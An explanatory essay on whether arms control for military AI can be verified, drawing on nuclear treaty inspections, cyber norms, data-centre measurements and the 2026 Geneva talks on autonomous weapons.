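# Whether arms control for AI can be verified

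## Arms control and how compliance is checked

In arms control, states that might one day fight each other agree to limit their weapons or what their armed forces may do with them. Most of the experience comes from nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counted more than a dozen nuclear agreements with rules for checking compliance, spread over more than fifty years. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in drones, missiles and software that proposes targets to commanders, and some researchers and campaigners want states to agree on limits for these uses too. Such limits would be worth little if no state could tell whether another was keeping them. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether states are complying, and people disagree about whether it is possible for AI at all.

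Arms control researcher Thomas Reinhold reported in 2022 that arguments against hard, verifiable arms control for AI dominated the debate. He countered that AI does offer starting points, things that inspectors could count or measure and negotiators could limit.

Sceptics most often argue that AI will be exceptionally hard to control because it has civilian origins and countless uses unrelated to war. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, agrees at least that a ban on every military use is probably infeasible. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) added three practical obstacles: complexity, because even good engineers cannot decipher much of the software that machine learning produces; invisibility, because an observer cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether a person or a program is in control; and secrecy, because states and companies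 guard their algorithms closely. Mittelsteadt thought inspectors could work around all three.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to the aim of controlling AI arms, so no inspection method would answer their objection. Their argument starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which they also use to explain how much the United States and China are spending on it.

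### Hard and soft measures

Hard arms control means binding limits on weapons or activities, with agreed ways to check compliance. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes a state's actions more transparent without limiting its arms. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, similarly distinguish CBMs, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, from traditional arms control, which does so through agreed limits and reductions. They want AI researchers to work on arms control, but concede that it may be too early for limits on AI and that CBMs may have to do for now.

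The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. Zagorski (2024) includes among its examples the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987 and the channel that kept American and Russian forces in Syria out of each other's way from 2015, neither of which limited anything. But some military CBMs include their own inspections. These CBMs can stand alone, like the Vienna Document of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or form part of a hard regime, as in the treaty that capped conventional forces in Europe.

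A political declaration is even softer. It is a public statement of intended conduct that is not legally binding and normally includes no way to check compliance. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia issued one in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, agreeing that nuclear war must never be fought. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Vladimir Putin said that the text set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

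Reinhold also sorts measures by what they act on, in four groups taken from the scholars Mölling and Neuneck:

- Declaratory measures, in which a state announces what it will or will not do.
- Usage-related measures, which restrict how forces employ a weapon, whatever they own.
- Trade and proliferation measures, which restrict who may sell or pass on the weapon and its ingredients.
- Information exchange, in which states tell each other about forces, plans or incidents.

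Each group can include both hard and soft measures. A rule on use can be part of a treaty with inspectors or just announced in a press release, and a data exchange can be a courtesy or the first step of a verification system.

### From declaration to judgement

United Nations bodies define verification as "the collection, collation and analysis of information in ..." about a party's compliance (quoted in Mittelsteadt). In the stronger nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), verification worked roughly as follows.

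1. Each side declared the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons.
2. Each side compared the declaration with what it saw through national technical means, that is, its own satellites, radars and other intelligence sources.
3. Inspectors visited declared sites and checked the entries, mostly by simple measurement. This is on-site inspection.
4. Each government judged whether the other was in compliance.

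Once a country has declared where its missiles are, a satellite photograph of a single missile anywhere else shows a violation, even if nobody knows the true total. Without the declaration, the photograph would prove only that the missile exists. Some treaties have operated with less verification. Baker notes that under the first strategic arms agreements of the 1970s, the two sides had no inspections and relied on satellites and presumably spies.

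The last step is a political judgement about compliance, in which leaders decide what the inspectors' measurements mean and how to respond. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty set up a standing forum, the Special Verification Commission, to handle disputes.

Writers on AI often borrow from nuclear verification without saying which kind they mean. Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon, distinguishes two kinds in *Trust, but P(verify)*. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks inside a country that its civilian nuclear programme is in fact civilian, with safeguards aimed at the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The second is between rival states that may both keep weapons, and each wants to know that the other stays within the agreed limits. These checks between rivals have no standard form. The INF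 Treaty put inspectors at factory gates, while the monitoring system for a nuclear test ban uses remote sensors at 300 stations, according to Baker.

States declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure it, verify the layout of plants and keep surveillance equipment running there. For a long time the system concentrated on declared plants, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably. To find undeclared sites, the agency still relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence services. In Baker's tally, the strongest version of each type of nuclear verification (safeguards, arms limits, test bans) has had no known major failure, and the failures occurred under weaker earlier versions.

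IAEA safeguards and the INF Treaty suit different AI agreements. A rule that bars commercial data centres from certain activities resembles safeguards, and writers on AI usually have this kind of rule in mind when they cite the IAEA. A limit on the military AI of two hostile powers is closer to the INF Treaty, because each side must let the other's inspectors near things it would rather hide. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI.

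### Nitze's standard

The usual standard for how good verification must be comes from Paul Nitze, the American official who led the early INF negotiations. He set it out in a speech defending the new treaty on 15 December 1987, which is now in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Under this standard, verification should catch the other side if it goes beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", and do so in time to respond. The prospect of detection then also deters violations.

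Nitze argued that a hidden missile would do the Soviets little good. They could not test it, train troops to operate it or maintain bases for it without American intelligence detecting the activity, and without those things it would not be a significant military capability. He did not promise that the Soviets could hide nothing. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of preventing all concealment, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil.

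A February 1988 newspaper cutting in the same file describes a dispute in the Pentagon over the starting count of Soviet SS-20 missiles. The Soviets had declared 650, and the Secretary of State accepted that number. According to the newspaper's sources, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency was asked by his superiors to reduce his own estimate. Inspectors can watch the destruction of every declared missile without learning whether others were left undeclared.

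The treaty's later history tested the other half of the standard, which concerns responding to violations. Inspection rights ended in 2001, after thirteen years. *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (Kristensen, 2014) dates the apparent first launch of a banned Russian cruise missile to 2007, when only national technical means remained. The United States made its accusation public seven years later. American officials had pressed the matter in meetings since 2013, and in October 2016 they called a session of the Special Verification Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records little progress in the meetings, because Russia kept denying the violation.

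President Trump left the treaty in 2019 over this missile, the 9M729. Russia has since fired it dozens of times in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). Ukrainian prosecutors say that one flew more than 1,200 kilometres, while the treaty's limit was 500. Detection therefore worked, though slowly, but the United States lacked a response that would bring Russia back into compliance or deny it the benefit of the violation.

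### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The same treaty provides the best-known example of a measurement settling a question of compliance. It gave both parties three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). This covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Soviets went on assembling the SS-25 at the Votkinsk plant, where they had assembled the SS-20, and planned to station it at former SS-20 bases.

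According to the official history of the inspections, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had physically similar first stages, and their canisters and railcars were similar in size and weight. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three. Inside the closed canisters, the second stages differed in length by twenty centimetres, with one measuring 2.87 metres and the other 3.07 metres. Fujimoto and Benz describe the two missiles less exactly, as externally identical.

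At Votkinsk, up to thirty resident American inspectors watched the gates day and night. They could not enter the plant, but they could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and pass it through an X-ray system called CargoScan to find the length and diameter of its contents. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened. A matching Soviet team was stationed outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

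The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to the magnetic tapes on which it stored data, among other things, and in March they moved three missiles out past the Americans without letting them be scanned. The Secretary of State protested, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes. The scanner was running by the end of March.

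At the converted bases inspectors relied on neutrons. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, and three warheads give off a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, with Soviet escorts confirming the data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* gives the procedure that followed:

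1. Inspectors arrived at short notice, set up their detector and measured only the exterior of each canister, while the hosts watched and recorded the same data.
2. Both sides compared the result with the benchmark. If it differed by no more than 50 percent, the missile passed.
3. If it differed by more, the hosts had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

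A tolerance of 50 percent sounds lax. It was usable because the question had only two answers, one warhead or three.

Fetter, Frolov and colleagues explain in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (1990) that neutron counters generally register neutrons of all energies together, whereas gamma-ray detectors can pick out precise energies, which depend on the isotopes inside. They also warn that firing X-rays or neutrons into an object may reveal sensitive information. A passive neutron count from outside the canister could distinguish an SS-25 missile from an SS-20 while revealing much less about the warhead's design than either method.

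Someone might deceive inspectors who rely on so coarse a measurement. Fetter and colleagues calculated the distance at which a warhead's neutrons equal the natural background. If S neutrons leave the warhead each second, and b background neutrons cross each square metre each second, the distance is r = √(S / 4πb). Taking b as 50, a model warhead with four kilograms of plutonium (S of about 400,000) stands out from the background up to 25 metres away. For one with a uranium core and a tungsten casing (S of about 30), the distance is 20 centimetres, which is inside the warhead. They doubted that either superpower owned such a weapon, but thought it could probably be designed. The random opening gave some protection against such tricks.

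Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has nothing like the neutron detector, which provides a physical measurement that trained experts can check against an objective standard. The nearest equivalent they see is research that tries to read a model's internal workings, but they judge that it cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### Why a model is harder to count than a missile

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input, such as a question or a radar image, to produce an output. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. For each example, the computer calculates how far the model's output was from the right one and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a huge number of examples.

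A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Engineers measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations). AI chips are processors built for this kind of calculation, and the largest training runs use thousands of them at once.

Training an AI model produces a file that is easy to copy. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An INF inspector who watched a missile being destroyed knew there was one fewer, but inspectors who watch a state delete a file can't tell whether it has kept other copies. They also might not be able to tell from the file what it is for, since AI is dual use and the same weights may sort satellite pictures for a farm ministry or an artillery brigade.

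Nitze's argument that a hidden missile is of little use in war without testing, a crew or a base also applies poorly to AI, because a hidden copy of a model needs no upkeep and its owner can test it indoors. The copy does need chips to run on, and chips are physical objects made in factories and kept in buildings. Baker therefore looked to chips as something to count, provided that engineers first develop ways to inspect the hardware without exposing what runs on it.

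Fujimoto and Benz, following an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, mention two further differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies rather than governments are building AI, and the technology may change before diplomats finish drafting an agreement. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers both problems overstated. It argues that armies absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would still apply to capabilities that remain in flux for years. And because AI is commercial, some of its standards and testing practices are already public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than those of a classified programme.

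### Nuclear arms control after New START

Nuclear arms control, the model that AI treaties would copy, is in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped deployed warheads at 1,550 on each side and provided for regular on-site inspections. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* traces Sandia's neutron detectors to the INF equipment, though New START inspectors used them to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

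*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to New START's central limits in the meantime, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found no negotiations under way with either Russia or China in December. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because it says its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). The declaration from the Shenzhen summit promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it.

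Perry World House attributes the failure to extend New START largely to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up, and doubts that a model made for two superpowers can be adapted to three. The lapse also leaves AI negotiators without a working precedent. Every strong nuclear verification system that Baker examined grew out of a weaker one, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more.

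## Cyber weapons and norms without inspection

Cyber weapons are programs that break into computers to damage them, take control of them or copy their data. Armed forces and intelligence services have used them for years, but no treaty caps them or provides for inspections to find them. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives four reasons: states cannot measure each other's strength, cannot predict what new techniques will do in war, cannot monitor compliance, and would find it hard to punish violations. For *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), Reinhold and two colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed ten experts. The main obstacles they found included a lack of definitions, means of verification and political will. Some of the scholars they read had concluded that cyber arms control was impossible, while others still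 thought it urgent.

### The case against inspection

Inspectors cannot weigh malware as they could weigh a railcar at Votkinsk. Its owner can copy it in seconds, split it between several machines, or keep it in a country that never joined the treaty. As with AI model weights, deleting one copy may leave others, and even finding a copy is difficult. *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes hidden volumes, encrypted areas of a disk that look like free space to anyone without the right software and password. Counting cyber weapons would also be a poor guide to military strength because, as Borghard and Lonergan point out, some work only against one particular system, and only if the attacker already has access to it.

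Dual use is another problem. Companies pay specialists to break into their networks and find weak points before criminals do, and the specialists' tools work the same way as an intruder's. Reinhold and Reuter argue that if inspectors found such tools on a military computer, it would not prove a violation. They make a possible exception for custom software made only for attack, but most cyber attacks in recent years, including those that analysts attribute to states, relied on off-the-shelf tools.

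This also makes it hard to define a cyber weapon in a treaty. According to Reinhold, malicious code becomes a weapon only when combined with a flaw in software or hardware and an intended effect. An inspector might see the code and perhaps the flaw, but not the intention. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* compares this to biological weapons, where a programme to develop an agent looks almost identical to research on protecting against it.

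Inspection could also destroy the value of what it examines. Many of the best attacks exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, used several. Updates and patches interrupt an attack, according to *cyber arms control*, a unit in an online course on non-proliferation, so intelligence agencies and armed forces are always looking for new flaws. A missile still works after a foreign inspector X-rays it, but a government that shows an inspector a zero-day has to assume that the inspector's government will fix the flaw or use it.

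Such secrets can last for years. Reinhold and Reuter cite a RAND study that put the average life of a zero-day exploit at 6.9 years and estimated that, after one year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of a stockpile. Inspection would also expose weaknesses in the host's defences. Malware could be on any government network, so inspectors would need access to all of them and would learn where each was vulnerable. Borghard and Lonergan call it "unfathomable" that a state would agree to such access.

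Reinhold and several co-authors designed a system called ExTRUST that partly avoids the secrecy problem. States compare their stocks of flaws under encryption and learn only which ones they have in common. They could then have those flaws repaired, and each would know that the other had lost the same weapon. This would reduce stockpiles without inspectors, though a state could leave its best flaws out of the comparison.

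A treaty could instead ban certain attacks and ignore the tools. States would then have to establish who was behind an attack, and attackers hide their identity by routing attacks through the computers of uninvolved third parties. Borghard and Lonergan accept that attribution has improved. But states differ in how well they can do it, and the one that detects a violation still has to convince the others. Borghard and Lonergan also see no good substitute for Cold War satellites, which let states observe missile bases without entering them. To observe a rival's cyber forces, a state would have to break into their networks. The rival could not tell whether the intruder was checking compliance, spying for some other reason or preparing an attack, and might respond as if an attack were coming.

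The arguments about copying, shared tools and secrecy hold up well, but they concern the possession of cyber weapons. Attribution concerns their use, where verification has a better record. *APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant, traced break-ins at 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant's analysts had watched the intruders log in to their own attack servers 1,905 times, and in 97 percent of those sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. The following year American prosecutors charged five officers of the unit. However, the intruders had stayed inside a victim's network for 356 days on average, and the campaign had been running since at least 2006. By Nitze's standard, attribution after seven years would be too late for most purposes.

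### What states agreed instead

Governments settled for rules of conduct, contact points and export licences. In July 2015 a group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, issued a UN report with eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, a state should not:

- damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law;
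- knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber attacks;
- harm another country's computer emergency teams, or use its own for attacks.

States should also encourage people to report software flaws and should try to stop malicious tools from spreading. The experts did not provide for inspections or for a body to rule on violations.

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others, including a second attack on the Ukrainian grid in 2016 and the NotPetya malware of 2017, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Russia denied involvement. If the charges are right, Russia broke the norm on critical infrastructure within months of its experts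 agreeing to it, and American prosecutors took almost five years to bring a public case.

Since then UN diplomats have mostly repeated the norms and argued about where to discuss them. An expert group failed to reach consensus in 2017, and two UN groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms in 2021. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Lopez Conte, 2026) covers the next round of talks, from 2021 to 2025. The working group's successor is the Global Mechanism, which the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), describes as a permanent forum for discussions led by states.

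The Global Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July. According to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegates discussed threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weaker defences. Verification was not on the agenda. Some delegates objected to how the chair had chosen the leaders of two working groups, and others to the exclusion of outside organisations. Several states complained that operations by governments, criminals and activist hackers were becoming harder to tell apart, and that governments were using proxies to deny responsibility. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counted only 37 states that had published a position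 on how international law applies in cyberspace.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, adopted eleven cyber confidence-building measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. Members may name contact points, exchange views on threats, share their terminology and consult each other when an incident raises tension. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Confidence Building Measures*, treat such steps as an option for adversaries who find arms control "a bridge too far". Unlike the OSCE's Vienna Document, the cyber measures include no inspections. They are also voluntary, so a government that fails to answer a call has broken no obligation.

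The United States and China made the narrowest commitment. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, intended to give companies a commercial advantage. The commitment did not cover ordinary espionage. The two governments also promised a hotline and a regular ministerial dialogue on cybercrime.

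At first the understanding seemed to work. The security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so at least part of it must have had other causes. These may include a reorganisation of the Chinese army and the American charges against the officers of Unit 61398. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from technology companies in several countries on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused Beijing of breaking its 2015 promise. China rejected the accusation. The wording of the promise makes such disputes hard to settle, because even a fully documented theft does not show whether the thieves meant to help a company or an army.

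Export controls are the only one of these measures with some legal force, which comes from national law. Under the 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. After revelations that repressive governments were using European surveillance products against journalists and activists, France and Britain proposed extending the controls, and the members adopted the extension in 2013. It covers systems for monitoring internet traffic and products that create, install or control "intrusion software", meaning software that evades or defeats a computer's protection to extract data or change the computer's behaviour. The intrusion software itself is exempt because the drafters wanted to control its producers, not people who might unknowingly carry it on an infected phone. Companies in member states now need a licence to export the listed products.

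Security researchers objected in 2015, when the American government tried to put the extension into domestic law. They feared that the vague definition would cover their testing tools, and that they would need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. According to the Stimson Center, changes in 2016 and 2017 exempted disclosing flaws and responding to incidents, depending on the user's intent. Licensing officials can ask an exporter about intent and refuse the licence if the answer is unconvincing, but an arms inspector who finds the same program on a disk has less evidence of how it is meant to be used.

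Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot force each other to apply its rules, China is not a member, and all decisions need consensus. The United States has accused Russia of using the consensus requirement to block new controls since 2022. At the UN plenary in July 2026, states were still complaining about the spread of commercial spyware and intrusion tools.

### Measuring the building

Reinhold and Reuter do not think that this is all states can do. They sort established methods of verification into four groups: locating objects, counting them, measuring them against a threshold, and tracing their trade. Software defeats three of these, but they think that thresholds could work. Software has to run on machines, and a large installation has physical features that an outsider can measure without reading anything on the disks. They list five:

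- the power supply, and how much of it the site is using;
- the capacity of the cooling system, and how much heat the site gives off;
- the bandwidth of its data connections, and how much traffic they carry;
- the number and capacity of its links to outside networks;
- the number of staff it needs to maintain the computers.

Data centre operators already record most of this data for their own purposes. Processor speeds and storage would be more informative, but inspectors would need access to every machine to measure them. The readings are most useful when tracked over months or years, because a sudden rise could reveal a new capability.

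Reinhold and Reuter would chain the log entries to keep the host from rewriting old readings. Each new entry would include a hash of the earlier data, a short code that changes if anyone alters that data. A host who edited last year's power reading would invalidate every entry since. The chain does not protect against a rigged meter, whose false readings would go into the log like any others. Reinhold and Reuter leave preventing such tampering to further research.

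An invented military cyber unit shows how this would work. A state declares that the unit has one building, which draws 1 megawatt of electricity and has two data links and 20 maintenance technicians. If each server, with its share of the cooling, uses 500 watts, the building holds about 2,000 servers. Two years later it draws 4 megawatts and has six links and 70 technicians. Four megawatts is enough for about 8,000 servers. If the state still declares 2,000, the other parties have good grounds to demand an explanation.

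The measurements also check one another. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a host who hides a generator still has to get rid of 4 megawatts of heat, which a thermal camera might detect. A fixed power limit would need regular revision, however. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a 10-kilowatt cap, under which a facility could gain a great deal of computing power over several years just by replacing old machines with more efficient ones.

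None of these figures shows what the unit is for. The 8,000 servers would use much the same amount of electricity whether they were guessing foreign passwords, storing intercepted calls, training the army's own defenders or running its payroll. An attack also doesn't need a large building. Twenty hackers could work from a hotel on laptops that draw 50 watts each, or 1 kilowatt in total, which is less than an electric kettle uses.

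Traffic volume is not much better as a warning sign. Mandiant saw the Chinese group take 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, and presented this as a large theft. Spread evenly, that is about 2 megabits per second, or one five-thousandth of the capacity of a single 10-gigabit link.

Unit 61398 provides a real test of Reinhold and Reuter's approach. They cite it in support, although they place the unit in Beijing and it was in Shanghai. Mandiant knew that the unit's main building had twelve storeys and about 12,000 square metres of floor space, and that China Telecom had provided special fibre-optic lines for it in the name of national defence. The analysts estimated a staff of "hundreds, and perhaps thousands" from the size of the premises, a range that may span a factor of ten. They learned the unit's purpose from other evidence, such as its demand for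 recruits with English and training in network operations, and above all from the traces that intruders had left in victims' networks. Even then, they could not quite rule out that another secret organisation was doing the hacking from just outside the unit's gates.

To learn more about what a site is used for, Reinhold and Reuter propose a second set of measurements at the points where it connects to the internet. Monitors would record who exchanged data with whom, when and how much, without storing the content. They would also flag connections to anonymity services such as Tor, and traffic that matches known methods of attack. This could catch a careless unit, but the records would be far more sensitive than an electricity bill because they would show whom the unit was spying on. Reinhold and Reuter suggest storing only the network at the other end, not the individual computer. That may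 still reveal too much for a military unit, since a rival that saw its own defence ministry's network in the log would know it had been a target.

Zero-day attacks would escape these monitors at first, because nobody can look for the pattern of an unknown flaw. Once the flaw became public, inspectors could search stored traffic for it, provided they had kept enough of the content. But such flaws have an average life of 6.9 years, so the search might come long after the attack. The physical measurements therefore could not verify a ban on attacks, but they would suit a cap on the size of declared sites, or a confidence-building measure in which states show each other that their cyber forces are not growing.

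### From malware to AI models

How far this pessimism applies to AI depends on the stage of a model's life. Borghard and Lonergan write that malicious software "can be developed just about anywhere", and a capable programmer can write a cyber weapon on a laptop. Training the largest AI models, by contrast, requires the large stocks of chips that Baker hopes inspectors can count. Power use, heat and staff numbers are also better evidence of this training than of hacking, because training such a model takes a lot of electricity.

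Once training ends, a model's weights can be copied as easily as malware, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Inspectors may therefore be unable to check a limit after training that they could check during it, and dual use remains a problem at both stages.

The secrecy argument is weaker for AI. A zero-day loses its value when the other side learns of it, but a model works just as well after a rival learns that it exists. A state would therefore lose less by declaring a model than by declaring a software flaw, although an inspector who studied the model closely might learn how to fool it or be tempted to copy it.

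So far, diplomats have mainly borrowed the softer measures of cyber diplomacy for AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) draws lessons for military AI from cyber diplomacy, highlighting cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents but included no means of verification, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

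## Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The talks could still produce a binding treaty, which most participating governments want. The United States and Russia do not want one, and the convention's rules let either country block it.

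The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which the parties add protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. The latest of its five protocols, adopted in 2003, covers explosives left behind after wars. None of the five provides for inspections.

### From expert meetings to a draft text

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. These meetings continued until 2016, when a review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is open to every party, and its members represent their governments.

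In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The first is that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that protects civilians and limits how armies fight, applies fully to these weapons. Under others, humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and states should review new weapons for legality and protect them against hacking and theft. Most of the principles restated duties that states already had. They are not legally binding and give states no way to check each other's compliance.

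In 2023 the parties gave the group the more ambitious task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy an instrument can be anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines, so this wording postponed the main dispute. From 2024 the Dutch chair collected the elements in a "rolling text" and revised it over successive sessions. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that took that view.

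The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Diplomats said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). Human Rights Watch concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress made but is still enough to start negotiating from (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

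On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. The resolution did not say that the instrument should be binding, so a government could vote for it and still prefer guidelines.

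### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what the group should do next. They had two main proposals before them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period.

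Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the wording through the final night. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 early in the week. The text then changed as follows:

- By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
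- On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
- Around 2:00 on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
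- By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions removed in the last step. The parties then approved a two-year mandate for the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, they will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting is finished. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them will be able to block a protocol then, as Russia could in November.

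During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted the states in favor of a binding text, under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one, so the headline slightly overstates the count.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed it but conceded that it could be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on a treaty to start in 2026.

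### What governments want

The United States holds that international humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war, and that something like guidelines would be better than a treaty. Le Poidevin quotes a senior diplomat as saying that this position had hardened in the six months before September, and reports that Washington formally approached at least six countries for support. In 2023 the United States also launched a political declaration on military AI, which, like guidelines, is voluntary. At the November conference the American delegation said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. It remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

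Russia also argues that existing law is sufficient. In a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, it wrote that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, within the consensus framework. Russia was more obstructive than the United States in November. It blocked the agenda on the first day, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept.

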